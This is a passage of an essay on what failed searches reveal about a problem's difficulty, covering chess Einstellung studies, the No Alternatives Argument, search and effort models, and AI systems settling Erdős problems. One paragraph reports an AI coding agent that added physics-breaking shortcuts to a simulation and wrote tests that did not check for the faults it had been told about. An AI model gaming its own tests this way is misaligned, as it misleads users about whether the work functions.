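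Bilalić and colleagues found the same effect in strong chess players. They set up a position with a well-known five-move win, the smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. It also contained a less familiar win in three moves. All the players saw the familiar win quickly, and then said they were looking for a shorter one. Half of the International Masters found it, compared with 18% of the Masters, who rank below them, and none of the Candidate Masters, who rank lower still. When the researchers moved one piece so that the familiar win no longer worked, every player who had missed the shorter one found it.

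To measure the size of the effect, the researchers gave the altered position to weaker players. Players about three standard deviations less skilled did roughly as well as the stronger players had done when the familiar win was available. For example, 13% of players one standard deviation above average found the shorter win, compared with 18% of Masters in the original position. The comparison for Candidate Masters is only rough, because both groups scored zero, the lowest possible score. Other chess problems gave similar results.

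The researchers also tracked the eyes of new groups of Candidate Masters. Those whose position allowed the familiar win said they had looked for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares it used. So a sincere report of a thorough search can be a poor guide to how likely the search was to find a solution if one existed. According to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, one player reasoned that he would have noticed such a simple solution.

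Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, recorded the eye movements of experts and novices in positions with a familiar move and a better one elsewhere on the board. When the familiar move was good but not the best, some experts gradually stopped looking at it and found the better one. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. People may therefore be more likely to miss a simple solution when they already have a complicated one that works than when they have none. But many of Luchins's volunteers stayed stuck on the water-jar problems after their method had failed, which is a reason not to rely on this too much.

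### From puzzles to research communities

These experiments measure how often people find a simple solution that exists. They don't show how often real problems have one, because the experimenters made sure that theirs did. The experimenters also chose puzzles they expected people to get wrong, so people may well be more likely to find a simple solution to an ordinary problem when one exists.

The participants also worked alone, mostly for minutes, while researchers work for years and read one another's results. Even without those advantages, a group is much less likely than one person to miss a solution. About 41% of people in the Lego experiment found the cheapest solution without a reminder. If ten people with that chance of success worked independently, the chance that all of them would miss it is about 0.5%. A bias that misleads most individuals is therefore unlikely to stop a community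 from finding a solution, as long as it doesn't mislead everyone.

The Candidate Masters are a more worrying case, because none of them found the shorter win while the familiar one was available. Ten more players of the same strength and training would probably have missed it too. A stronger player might have found it, and so might an equally strong player who had never learned the smothered mate, though there may be no such players.

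Research training somewhat resembles Luchins's experiment, since students work through long series of problems that their textbooks' methods can solve. But researchers in different fields learn different methods, and newcomers keep arriving. None of these experiments measured how much researchers' blind spots overlap, and the strength of a community's failed search as evidence depends mostly on that. Mathematicians took nearly thirty years to find the short proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which shows that a capable community can miss a simple solution for a long time, but not how often this happens.

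If two groups have worked on the same set of problems, their results can be used to roughly estimate the chance that a group finds a simple solution when one exists. Suppose the first group finds simple solutions to 20 problems and the second to 10, with 5 problems in common. The first group found half of what the second group found, so its detection probability is about 50%. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many turn up in a later catch. The method assumes that the groups work independently. If they tend to miss the same solutions, the estimate will be too high.

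### The argument from competition

Defenders of the inference can reply that it hardly matters if each person is likely to miss a simple solution, because only one person has to find it. Suppose a thousand people know about a problem, and each has only a 1 in 200 chance of finding a simple solution if one exists. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is over 99%. Their all failing is therefore about 150 times as likely if there is no simple solution as if there is one.

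But only some of the thousand people count, because each must have been able to look, had a reason to, and been likely to share any answer they found. If just 20 people meet all three conditions, the detection probability drops below 10% and the likelihood ratio drops to 1.1.

A problem can be famous and still have only a handful of people equipped to solve it. Anyone walking down a street can see a banknote and pick it up, but far fewer people can see what is wrong with a hospital's rota, because they would need to work there. Far fewer, too, could have found a proof that relies on eigenvalues.

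People who could search for a simple solution may have little to gain from finding one. A drug company has little reason to pay for trials of a medicine whose patent has expired, since its rivals could sell the same medicine. Incentives within organisations can also discourage simple solutions that remove something. Hal Arkes, a psychologist at Ohio State University who took no part in the Lego study, told Science News that leaders who add people and money make friends, while cutting has serious downsides. Even people who would gain from a simple solution can miss it. The Lego participants paid for every piece they added, yet most of those who got no reminder left the block in place.

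Finally, someone who finds the answer may keep it secret. A trader who discovers a simple way to beat the market makes more money by telling nobody. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method of encryption that relies on the difficulty of factorising large numbers. Three researchers at MIT found it independently a few years later and published it, but the British government kept Cocks's work secret until 1997. An outsider in 1975 who concluded that nobody had found such a method because nobody had published one would have been wrong.

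Competition also fails when people trust it too much, as when nobody checks the banknote because everyone assumes it is fake. The argument is most convincing for a problem like a well-known puzzle with a cash prize, where thousands of people with different training can try and the winner has to show the answer to collect. It is much less convincing for a problem inside one firm or small speciality, where the few people who could look for a simple solution learned the same methods and already have something that works.

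## Hard problem or poor attempts

When people repeatedly fail to solve a problem, the problem may be hard, or they may have chosen approaches that could never have worked. Failure is likely in both cases, so to tell them apart we need to know more about the attempts than that they failed. A model from the philosophy of science shows how the two explanations get confused, and one from economics shows how to separate them.

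### The No Alternatives Argument

Physicists sometimes trust a theory that nobody can test yet. The distinctive effects that string theory predicts, for example, are many orders of magnitude beyond the reach of present experiments. One reason to trust such a theory is that nobody has found an alternative despite years of trying. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) used probabilities to work out when this is a good reason.

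Physicists treated the lack of alternatives as evidence for the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. From the 1980s they were convinced that nothing else could account for the data. They therefore expected to find a Higgs particle at the Large Hadron Collider, although they did not particularly trust any one version of the mechanism. They found one in 2012.

The model has four variables:

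- T: the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F: scientists have looked for an alternative and haven't found one. An alternative must meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments.
- Y: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has found them.
- D: the difficulty of finding one. This covers everything else that affects the search, including how complicated the problem is, how clever the scientists are and what equipment and mathematics they have.

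Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions about them:

1. If you already knew how many alternatives there were, learning that nobody had found one would not change your confidence in the theory.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of finding them.
3. Extra alternatives never make failure more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Extra alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
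5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that are both possible, the smaller number makes the theory strictly more probable and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure strictly more probable too.

From these they prove that

P(T given F) > P(T)

Failing to find an alternative to a theory raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The failure makes it more likely that there are few alternatives, and the fewer there are, the more likely it is that scientists have found the right theory. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as she isn't certain of it.

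Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the theory has either no alternatives or five, with equal probability. It has an 80% chance of being adequate if there are none and a 20% chance if there are five. Alternatives are equally likely to be easy or hard to find. If there are five, scientists miss them all 10% of the time when the alternatives are easy to find and 90% of the time when they are hard. If there are none, scientists will always find none.

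Failure then lowers the expected number of alternatives from 2.5 to about 1.7 and raises the probability of the theory from 50% to 60%. But it also raises the probability that alternatives are hard to find from 50% to 63%. The same failure would raise the probability of the theory to about 75% if scientists knew that alternatives were easy to find, but only to about 52% if they knew that alternatives were hard to find.

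Dawid and colleagues point out this weakness. The failure to find an alternative may support the theory less than it supports the claim that the problem is too complicated for current science. For the argument to work, a physicist has to show that in her case the failure supports the theory more, which they say is hard to prove in general.

### Criticisms and replies

Difficulty is probably not independent of the number of alternatives. For instance, strict constraints might allow only a few theories and also make each of them hard to find. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version of the theorem that doesn't assume independence.

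The conclusion doesn't hold for every kind of dependence, though. Suppose there is either one alternative that is fairly easy to find or five that are very well hidden, and that scientists would miss the single alternative 50% of the time and all five 90% of the time. Finding no alternative would then be evidence that there are five, and would make the theory less probable.

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, attacks the assumption that a theory's probability depends on how many alternatives it has. Dawid and colleagues argue that scientists can't select the true theory with perfect reliability from those that fit the data, so they are more likely to have the right one if there are few. Van Basshuysen replies that these scientists aren't selecting anything, since they have only one theory. If the fact that they settled on it counts in its favour, that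 is an appeal to authority, which is the kind of non-empirical evidence that Dawid and colleagues' proof was supposed to justify. The assumption would also follow if every possible theory were equally likely to be true, but he objects to treating theories like lottery tickets, especially theories nobody has thought of. He concludes that the proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already accept non-empirical evidence.

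He also offers a counterexample. Ten theories are equally likely, and a background hypothesis is true if any of the first five is. When scientists rule out the first theory, the probability of the background hypothesis falls from 50% to 44%. To reflect this fall, van Basshuysen lowers the probability of each of the other four theories that imply it to 9.9%, slightly below the original 10%. But the background hypothesis became less probable only because scientists ruled out the first theory, so he is counting the same evidence twice. Ruling out a rival can't by itself make the others less probable. If you apply Bayes' rule once, the probability of each of the nine remaining theories rises from 10% to about 11%.

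The charge of begging the question is harder to answer. The best reply relies on how ordinary experiments support a theory. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid explains that a successful prediction makes a theory more probable by eliminating rivals that conflict with the result, including ones nobody has thought of. An empiricist who accepts this should find it odd to call the number of surviving rivals irrelevant. She can still ask for evidence that scientists who find only one theory are usually right.

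Even if the argument is sound, its effect could be tiny. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the theorem guarantees only some increase in probability, while Dawid's defence of untested theories needs an increase that isn't negligible. In the example above, if the prior probability that there are no alternatives is 1% instead of 50%, failure to find an alternative raises the probability of the theory only from 20.6% to 21.2%.

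Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that a successful research field can plausibly have the priors that a significant effect requires. He and his colleagues had already sketched how a field's record could supply them. If similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, since otherwise scientists would have needed a lot of luck to find the right ones. The new theory then probably has few alternatives too. This is a reasonable answer for particle physics, but it makes the argument depend on outside evidence. Dawid conceded in 2017 that no argument of this kind can be shown to be significant by itself.

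Dawid and colleagues also suggest that philosophers could use the argument for their own theories, but add that philosophical theories have no record of empirical testing. Without such a record, nobody can measure how much support the argument gives.

### What carries over to simple solutions

To apply the model to simple solutions, let Y be the number of simple solutions that exist. Inferring that none exists from the fact that none has been found then corresponds to the step from F to Y. This step doesn't involve the assumption that van Basshuysen attacks, because its conclusion is about Y itself. Even if difficulty and Y are related, failing to find a simple solution can't be evidence that one exists, because failure is certain if there are none.

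The further step from "none exists" to "the problem is hard" corresponds to the link between Y and T and needs its own defence. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, provide the closest published version. They adapt the theorem to arguments such as "there is no good reason to believe this, so it is probably false". More good reasons would make the claim more probable, so failing to find any makes it less probable. Replacing "good reasons" with "simple solutions" and the claim with "this problem is easy" gives both steps of the argument at once.

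The theorem applies only if the existence of simple solutions makes a problem more likely to be easy, which depends on what "easy" means. It also assumes that failed attempts are evidence about whether the problem is easy only because they are evidence about how many simple solutions exist. This second assumption is false if a hard problem is one that takes a lot of effort to solve. Even if you knew that exactly one simple solution existed, decades of failure would be evidence that it was hard to find. The failure then supports "hard" more strongly than the theorem requires, if the attempts were competent.

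Eva and Hartmann attach an important restriction. Someone who counts the lack of arguments for a claim usually has to count the lack of arguments against it as well. Likewise, people who point out that nobody has found a simple solution should also ask whether anybody has tried to prove that none exists. If capable people have tried and failed to prove it, that is some evidence on the other side. (Menon rejects the analogy between Eva and Hartmann's argument and the original one.)

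The model's biggest limitation here is that the variable D combines the difficulty of the problem with the abilities of the people working on it. When failure makes a high value of D more probable, D could be high because the problem is hard or because the group of scientists is weak.

### When to return to an abandoned approach

Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models the difficulty of a problem separately from the validity of each approach to it. A person trying to solve a problem can think up a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost. Each approach is valid or flawed, independently of the others, and she can't tell which. Effort on a flawed approach never succeeds. Effort on a valid one succeeds at random, at a higher rate if the problem is easy than if it is hard, and she doesn't know which it is. She wants to succeed soon and has limited effort to spend at any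 moment.

If she does know how hard the problem is, her best policy is to work on one approach up to a fixed limit, then drop it and think up another. The limit is higher when new approaches take more effort to think up, and lower when valid approaches succeed faster. She never returns to an approach she dropped, because she learns nothing about it from failing with later ones, so trying a new approach is still the better bet.

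If she doesn't know how hard the problem is, her best policy is to return to old approaches. She works on the first up to a limit, then gives the second the same amount of effort. If neither has succeeded, she works on both together for a while before thinking up a third. In one of Wu's examples, she spends 1.06 units of time on each of the first two approaches and then 0.13 on both together. The limit rises each time she adds an approach.

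A researcher may return to her first approach after a second one fails, because the second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Valid approaches often fail for a long time on hard problems, so the first approach's failure is now weaker evidence that it was flawed.

This example uses illustrative numbers, not Wu's. Suppose that half of all approaches are valid, that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that valid approaches succeed at a rate of 1 per unit of effort if the problem is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. After one unit of failed effort on the first approach, the probability that it is valid drops from 50% to 37%. If three other approaches then fail after one unit each, the probability that the first is valid rises to 41%, even though nobody has worked on it further.

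The first approach's expected rate of success falls from 0.17 to 0.13 during those three failures, because the problem is probably hard. But the expected rate for a new approach falls further, from 0.27 to 0.20. The new approach now has a smaller advantage, and thinking it up still takes effort.

The contrast between known and unknown difficulty depends on the approaches looking equally good at the start. Wu notes that if some look better than others, a person may return to old ones even when she knows how hard the problem is, because the untried approaches that remain look less and less promising.

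### Variety and persistence

The same numbers show which failures are the best evidence that a problem is hard. If v is the share of approaches that are valid and λ is the rate at which valid ones succeed, the probability that K units of effort on one approach produce nothing is

S(K) = 1 − v + v × e^(−λK)

The first part, 1 − v, is the chance that the approach is flawed. The rest is the chance that it is valid but hasn't succeeded yet. For several approaches with equal effort, you multiply S(K) by itself once for each approach, separately for an easy problem and a hard one. Bayes' rule then gives the following results for four units of failed effort:

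| Failed effort | Chance of failure if easy | Chance of failure if hard | Probability that the problem is hard | Probability that every approach tried was flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four units on one approach | 51% | 72% | 59% | 81% |
| One unit on each of four approaches | 22% | 68% | 76% | 14% |

The total effort is the same in both rows, but four varied failed attempts are much stronger evidence that a problem is hard than one persistent failed attempt. When a single approach fails for a long time, it was most likely flawed, and a flawed approach would have failed on an easy problem too. Four approaches are unlikely to all be flawed unless they share a mistaken assumption, in which case they amount to one approach.

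After a certain point, further failure with the same approaches weakens the evidence that the problem is hard. With one approach, the probability that the problem is hard peaks at just under 60% after about 2.5 units of failed effort. By ten units it has fallen to 53%, because the approach is now almost certainly flawed, and failure with a flawed approach is not evidence about the problem. Wu uses the same effect to show that if hard problems only take longer to solve, the solver should never stop thinking up new approaches. After enough failure, she will conclude that all her existing approaches were flawed, and her estimate of the difficulty will move back towards where it began. If hard problems are impossible to solve, she eventually stops looking for new approaches.

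That last case is the closest to a search for a simple solution. If "hard" means that no simple solution exists, so no approach can find one, and the other numbers stay the same, then four units of effort on one approach raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 66%. Unlimited effort on that approach could not raise it above 67%. One unit on each of four approaches raises it to 82%, and one on each of ten raises it to 98%.

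Wu's model leaves out the time it can take to learn a method. In the model, a valid approach is as likely to succeed in the first hour as in any later one, so in these examples spreading the same effort over more approaches always gives stronger evidence that the problem is hard. Eight approaches with half a unit of effort each would raise the probability of "hard" to about 80%. In practice, someone may need to study a method for a year before she has any chance of succeeding with it. If so, eight people who each gave up on a different method after a month would have learned almost nothing about the problem.

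Incentives can also reduce the variety of approaches people try. Wu considers an entrepreneur who bears the cost of thinking up new approaches but has to share the reward for success with an investor. If the shares are fixed, the entrepreneur tries fewer approaches, and spends longer on each, than would be best for the two of them together. Researchers whose employers keep most of the value of a discovery may be in a similar position. If so, their failures are weaker evidence that a problem is hard than the total effort suggests.

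### Hardness as an excuse

An attempt can also fail because someone carries out a valid approach badly, even when the problem is manageable. In *The hard problem with hard problems*, the blogger drmaciver distinguishes "I tried to do something hard and I failed" from "I tried to do something hard and as a result I failed", two claims that people tend to confuse. For example, soufflés are supposedly hard to make, but that difficulty isn't why an attempt to make one out of cabbage fails.

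The post's more realistic examples are software projects with ambitious goals and almost no testing, where ordinary bugs constantly hold up the work. A former employer of drmaciver's blamed its troubles on rapid growth. Growth did cause many of them, but others came from bad policies that the organisation could have fixed. People expect to fail at hard things, so calling a problem hard protects them from feeling bad about failing. It also gives them an excuse not to look for the real cause, so they learn nothing from the failure.

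Errors like these weaken the evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose careless work cuts every success rate in the example above to a tenth. One failed unit on each of four approaches then raises the probability that the problem is hard to only 54%, though someone who didn't know about the carelessness would still put it at 76%.

Sometimes we can check directly whether a failure came from a hard problem or a poor attempt. drmaciver had asked Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to write a simulation of the solar system, and the simulation kept going wrong. A friend pointed out that simulating gravity is very hard. But drmaciver had already replaced the agent's gravity code with REBOUND, an established program written by people, and none of the faults had gone away. The agent was adding shortcuts that broke the laws of physics, and writing tests that didn't check for the faults it had been told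 about.

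## What effort spent and years open say about difficulty

A competent attempt with a valid approach can still fail because people stop too soon. If a hundred researcher-years of good work haven't solved a problem, we would like to know how many more it is likely to take. People can estimate the work well for some tasks, such as proofreading a 100,000-word book, because they have done many similar ones. But nobody knows even to within a factor of ten how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor, or to settle the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

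In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a model for problems like these in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*.

### The difficulty threshold

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a threshold, D. Once people have spent D units of effort, they solve the problem completely, and until then their work produces no results.

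Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of D has no reason to favour one scale over another. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads the prior evenly over orders of magnitude, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. If D could be anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, for example, it has a 25% chance of lying between 1 and 10, and the same chance of lying between 1,000 and 10,000. Statisticians call this prior log-uniform. It gives

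P(solved by the time total effort reaches z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. When z units of effort have failed, D must be greater than z. The searcher cuts away the values she has passed and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 100%. The chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is then about

1 / (z × ln(y/z))

This chance falls roughly as 1/z because every doubling of the total effort has the same prior chance of success. Going from 1,000 units to 2,000 takes ten times as many units as going from 100 to 200, so the same chance is spread more thinly. The fall is slightly slower than 1/z because ruling out low values of D raises the probability of the remaining values.

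Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed a related model for the difficulty of building a general-purpose artificial intelligence. Their model has no upper limit. The probability that D is greater than z is (x/z)^α, which is known as a Pareto distribution, and after z failed units the chance that the next one succeeds is

α / z

A smaller α means a greater chance that the problem needs far more effort than anyone has spent on it. Cotton-Barratt suspects that an upper limit is easier to judge than α.

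This example uses illustrative numbers, not Cotton-Barratt's. Suppose that D lies between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years and that 100 years of work have failed. If the problem is solvable, the chance that the next 100 years succeed is

ln(200/100) / ln(10,000/100) = 0.69 / 4.61

or about 15%. Before anyone started, the first 100 years had a 50% chance.

Some problems have no solution at all, though. Suppose there was a 20% prior probability that this problem is impossible. A hundred years of failure are certain if it is impossible and have a 50% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability that it is impossible rises to one third. The chance that the next 100 years succeed falls from 15% to about 10%. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

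| Failed researcher-years | Median difficulty, if solvable (researcher-years) | Probability that the problem is impossible | Chance that the next 100 years succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | about 320 | 25% | 26% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 33% | 10% |
| 1,000 | about 3,200 | 50% | 2% |

Failure here is much stronger evidence that the problem needs a lot of effort than that it has no solution. The first 100 years of failure raise the median difficulty tenfold, but even after 1,000 years the problem has a 50% chance of being solvable.

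One reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he would expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model gives the chances of success assuming that success is possible. If the probability that it is possible is p, the value of working on the problem is p times what it would be if success were known to be possible.

Unlike Wu's model, this one ignores how people divide their effort among approaches. Its upper limit can also mislead. After 9,000 failed years, the numbers above give a solvable problem a 51% chance of being solved in the next 500, but only because the prior rules out anything above 10,000 years. Anyone in that position should probably raise the limit rather than rely on the 51% figure.

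Cotton-Barratt mentions other cases where the prior shouldn't be even. If people know a slow method that is certain to work, like draining the lake to find the ring, then D has a known maximum and a good chance of being close to it. People may also see that they are nowhere near a solution. For example, an extra $100 spent on fusion today will not produce a working reactor today, whatever the formula implies.

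### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematicians don't usually record how many hours they spend on a conjecture, but they often know when someone first stated it. In 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that someone had about a 50% chance of settling P versus NP by 2024, based on how long 18 solved problems had stayed open. Readers objected that the sample left out problems that were still open.

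In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), Hisano and Sornette also included open problems. They looked up when each conjecture on Wikipedia's list was stated and when, if ever, it was proved or disproved. They found usable dates for 144 conjectures, of which 60 were solved and 84 were still open in January 2012.

Few mathematical conjectures are old enough to have waited centuries to be settled, because the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year from 1850 to 2000, close to the growth rate of the world's population. To allow for this, Hisano and Sornette generated artificial lists in which the number of new conjectures also grew by 2% a year and each conjecture's waiting time was drawn from a chosen probability distribution. They compared these lists with the real one from Wikipedia, leaving out waits of less than 20 years because Wikipedia seemed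 to be missing many conjectures that mathematicians had settled quickly.

Hisano and Sornette found that a constant chance of about 1% a year that an open mathematical conjecture is proved fitted their data reasonably well, and they could not reject it. That rate implies an average wait of 100 years for a proof.

If the rate is constant, years open are uninformative about the time remaining. The probability that an open conjecture stays open for another s years is

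e^(−0.01s)

and its age doesn't appear in the formula. A conjecture that is 10 years old and one that is 300 years old both have about a 10% chance of a solution in the next ten years.

If the work done each year stayed the same, a conjecture should be less likely to be solved the longer it has been open, because conjectures differ in difficulty and the easier ones should be solved first. Suppose half of all conjectures have a 5% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 0.1% chance. A conjecture still open after 50 years has about a 92% chance of belonging to the harder half, so it is much less likely to be solved in the next year than a new one.

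But the number of mathematicians has grown, which could cancel the effect. In the Pareto model, the chance of success depends on the percentage by which total effort grows. If α is 0.5 and total effort on a conjecture grows by 2% a year, its chance of being solved is 0.5 × 2%, or 1%, every year. The median conjecture then needs a further three times the effort people have already spent on it. Supplying that effort takes about 70 years whatever the conjecture's age, even though an old conjecture needs more work than a young one. Hisano and Sornette's data are compatible with this but don't show that it happened.

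The data are also compatible with a rate that falls over time. Hisano and Sornette tried three other distributions and found no significant differences in fit. One of these, the lognormal, implies that a conjecture has about a 1.1% chance of being solved each year when it is 50 years old and 0.5% when it is 300 years old. So we can't tell from these data whether a conjecture's age affects its chance of being solved.

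Hisano and Sornette warn that there is too little data, that the conditions under which mathematicians work have changed too much, and that conjectures get onto lists like Wikipedia's because they have resisted attempts to settle them or are important. The list therefore probably underrepresents conjectures that took only a few years or decades to settle, and the true average wait may be well under 100 years. They still offered a best guess of 41% for the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. It remained open, which is only slight evidence against their forecast because they gave that outcome a 59% chance.

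### Years without effort

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems during the twentieth century. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. On 31 October 2025 the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

Some of these problems, like that of the wheeled suitcase, already had solutions when people thought nobody had found one. In the same paper, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that they used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to search the literature and found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. They add that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems whose solutions were already in print. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted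 proof* (2025) concerns a problem that someone had solved before Erdős posed it.

Others were open because hardly anyone had worked on them. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Wong in *The Edge of Mathematics* that Erdős's problems include a few high-profile ones and many very obscure ones. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people have put into them. Many of those that AI systems solved had been forgotten until the website made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

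Two solvable problems that have both been open for 50 years can differ greatly in how likely more work is to solve them, depending on how much effort they have already received. Under the same prior as before, from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, if people have spent one researcher-year on the first problem, another researcher-year has about a 7.5% chance of solving it. If they have spent a hundred on the second, one more has about a 0.2% chance, so the extra work is about 35 times as likely to succeed on the neglected problem.

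A problem's reputation for difficulty can keep people from working on it. Aberdein (2019), in *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations*, cites the philosopher James Franklin's observation that doctoral supervisors have to choose problems that are open but likely to yield to a few years' work. This is sensible for students, but problems that look too hard then get less attention and stay open, which makes them look even harder.

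### AI systems and a fixed list of problems

AI systems can quickly put a lot of effort into old problems, so their results are some evidence of how hard those problems are. But a list of successes is a poor guide to the success rate. Tao has pointed out that people and companies have little incentive to report that their AI tool made no progress on a problem, and that such reports rarely spread.

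Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom avoided this problem by fixing the list in advance. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems on his site, picking those that seemed most difficult and interesting and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians had given most of them a lot of attention in recent decades. To succeed, an AI system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours.

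GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, settled 2 of the 68. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it settled three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
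| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, dating from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The fraction is one half for powers of two, and the best earlier construction lowered it to about 22%. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as you like.

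Problem 74 is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi considered infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable. This means that for any n points, you can delete a few of the lines between them and then colour the points with two colours so that joined points differ, and the number of deletions grows very slowly with n. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra proved that if the growth is slow enough, three colours always suffice.

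The repeated attempts give a rough measure of how often Astra finds a solution it is able to find. It never failed on problems 74 and 126, but a single attempt would probably have missed the solution to problems 548 and 571. Astra never settled 63 of the conjectures, and Adamczewski and Bloom ran it on 56 of those between two and five times each, or about three times on average. If Astra has a one in three chance per attempt on a conjecture it is able to settle, three independent attempts would all fail about 30% of the time. Three failures would then be only about 3.4 times as likely for a conjecture out of Astra's reach as for one within it. That ratio could be even lower, since problems 548 and 571 are in the table only because one attempt happened to work.

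A failed attempt also doesn't show that the model lacked the right idea. Lean's library is missing many standard results, and a model that needs one has to prove it from scratch, which can take more work than the main argument.

According to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. At least 12 of the 17 must be conjectures that Astra hadn't settled, including at least five of the 56 on which it had failed repeatedly. Several failures by one model were therefore weak evidence about what another could do a few weeks later.

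The full release contained 722 manuscripts. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors.

At a constant rate of 1% a year, about 0.17 of the 68 conjectures should be solved in three months. The actual number, 17, is a hundred times as many. The rate came from a different list of conjectures, but Bloom chose especially difficult ones, so the difference between the lists can't easily explain the gap. The threshold model fits the result better because it is based on effort rather than years. With α at 0.5, solving a quarter of the conjectures corresponds to an increase of about 78% in the total effort ever spent on them. AI systems could plausibly supply that much in a few months, if their effort is interchangeable with human effort.

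Other results from 2026 bear on Dean and Naibo's claim that computers had not yet settled a high-profile open question. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had found it.

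The Jacobian result fits Dean and Naibo's expectation that computers would succeed on statements that a single example can settle. Problem 548 doesn't fit it, because no single example could prove that every graph with enough lines contains every tree of a given size (a tree is a connected graph with no loops). Dean and Naibo also assume that the difficulty of the general case measures the difficulty of the questions mathematicians ask. The seventeen solutions to problems that a mathematician listed for their interest and difficulty are evidence against that premise.

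### How many had short solutions

When an AI system solves a problem quickly, the solution may not be short, though some have been. *Short proofs in combinatorics, probability and number theory II* (2026) presents an internal OpenAI model's answers to five of Erdős's problems. The answer to one, about when subtracting a square from a number can leave a prime, follows in a few steps from a theorem that the mathematician Pollack had already proved. Apparently nobody had taken those steps before.

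Systematic searches suggest that few of the problems listed as open were easy finds like this. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that an AI system went through 700 of them and experts evaluated its answers. Thirteen turned out to have solutions, of which eight were already in the literature and five seemed new. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-finding system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. Both searches could have missed short solutions, so these figures are lower bounds, and both used systems weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

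*Erdős problems in the AI era*, an online tracker, shows that the share of solved problems has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since the tracker's first snapshot. This increase includes work by humans and solutions that people found in old papers, so it doesn't measure how many problems AI solved or how many solutions were short.

AI systems have also relied heavily on existing work. *From Solvers to Research* counts about 120 results in which humans played no significant part. About half had comparable earlier literature, which the AI built on or people found afterwards. That share could rise as people find more old papers. Surveys of published claims are less reliable. For example, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) used a language model to infer from each paper's own description whether the paper had resolved an open problem, without checking the mathematics.

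Solved problems are a biased sample because short solutions are usually easier to find. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 open problems have short solutions, and that an AI system solves 40% of those but only 2% of the rest. It will solve 58 problems, and 40 of them, or 69%, will have short solutions. Someone who looked only at the solved problems might conclude that most open problems have short solutions, when only 10% did originally and about 6% of the remaining ones do.

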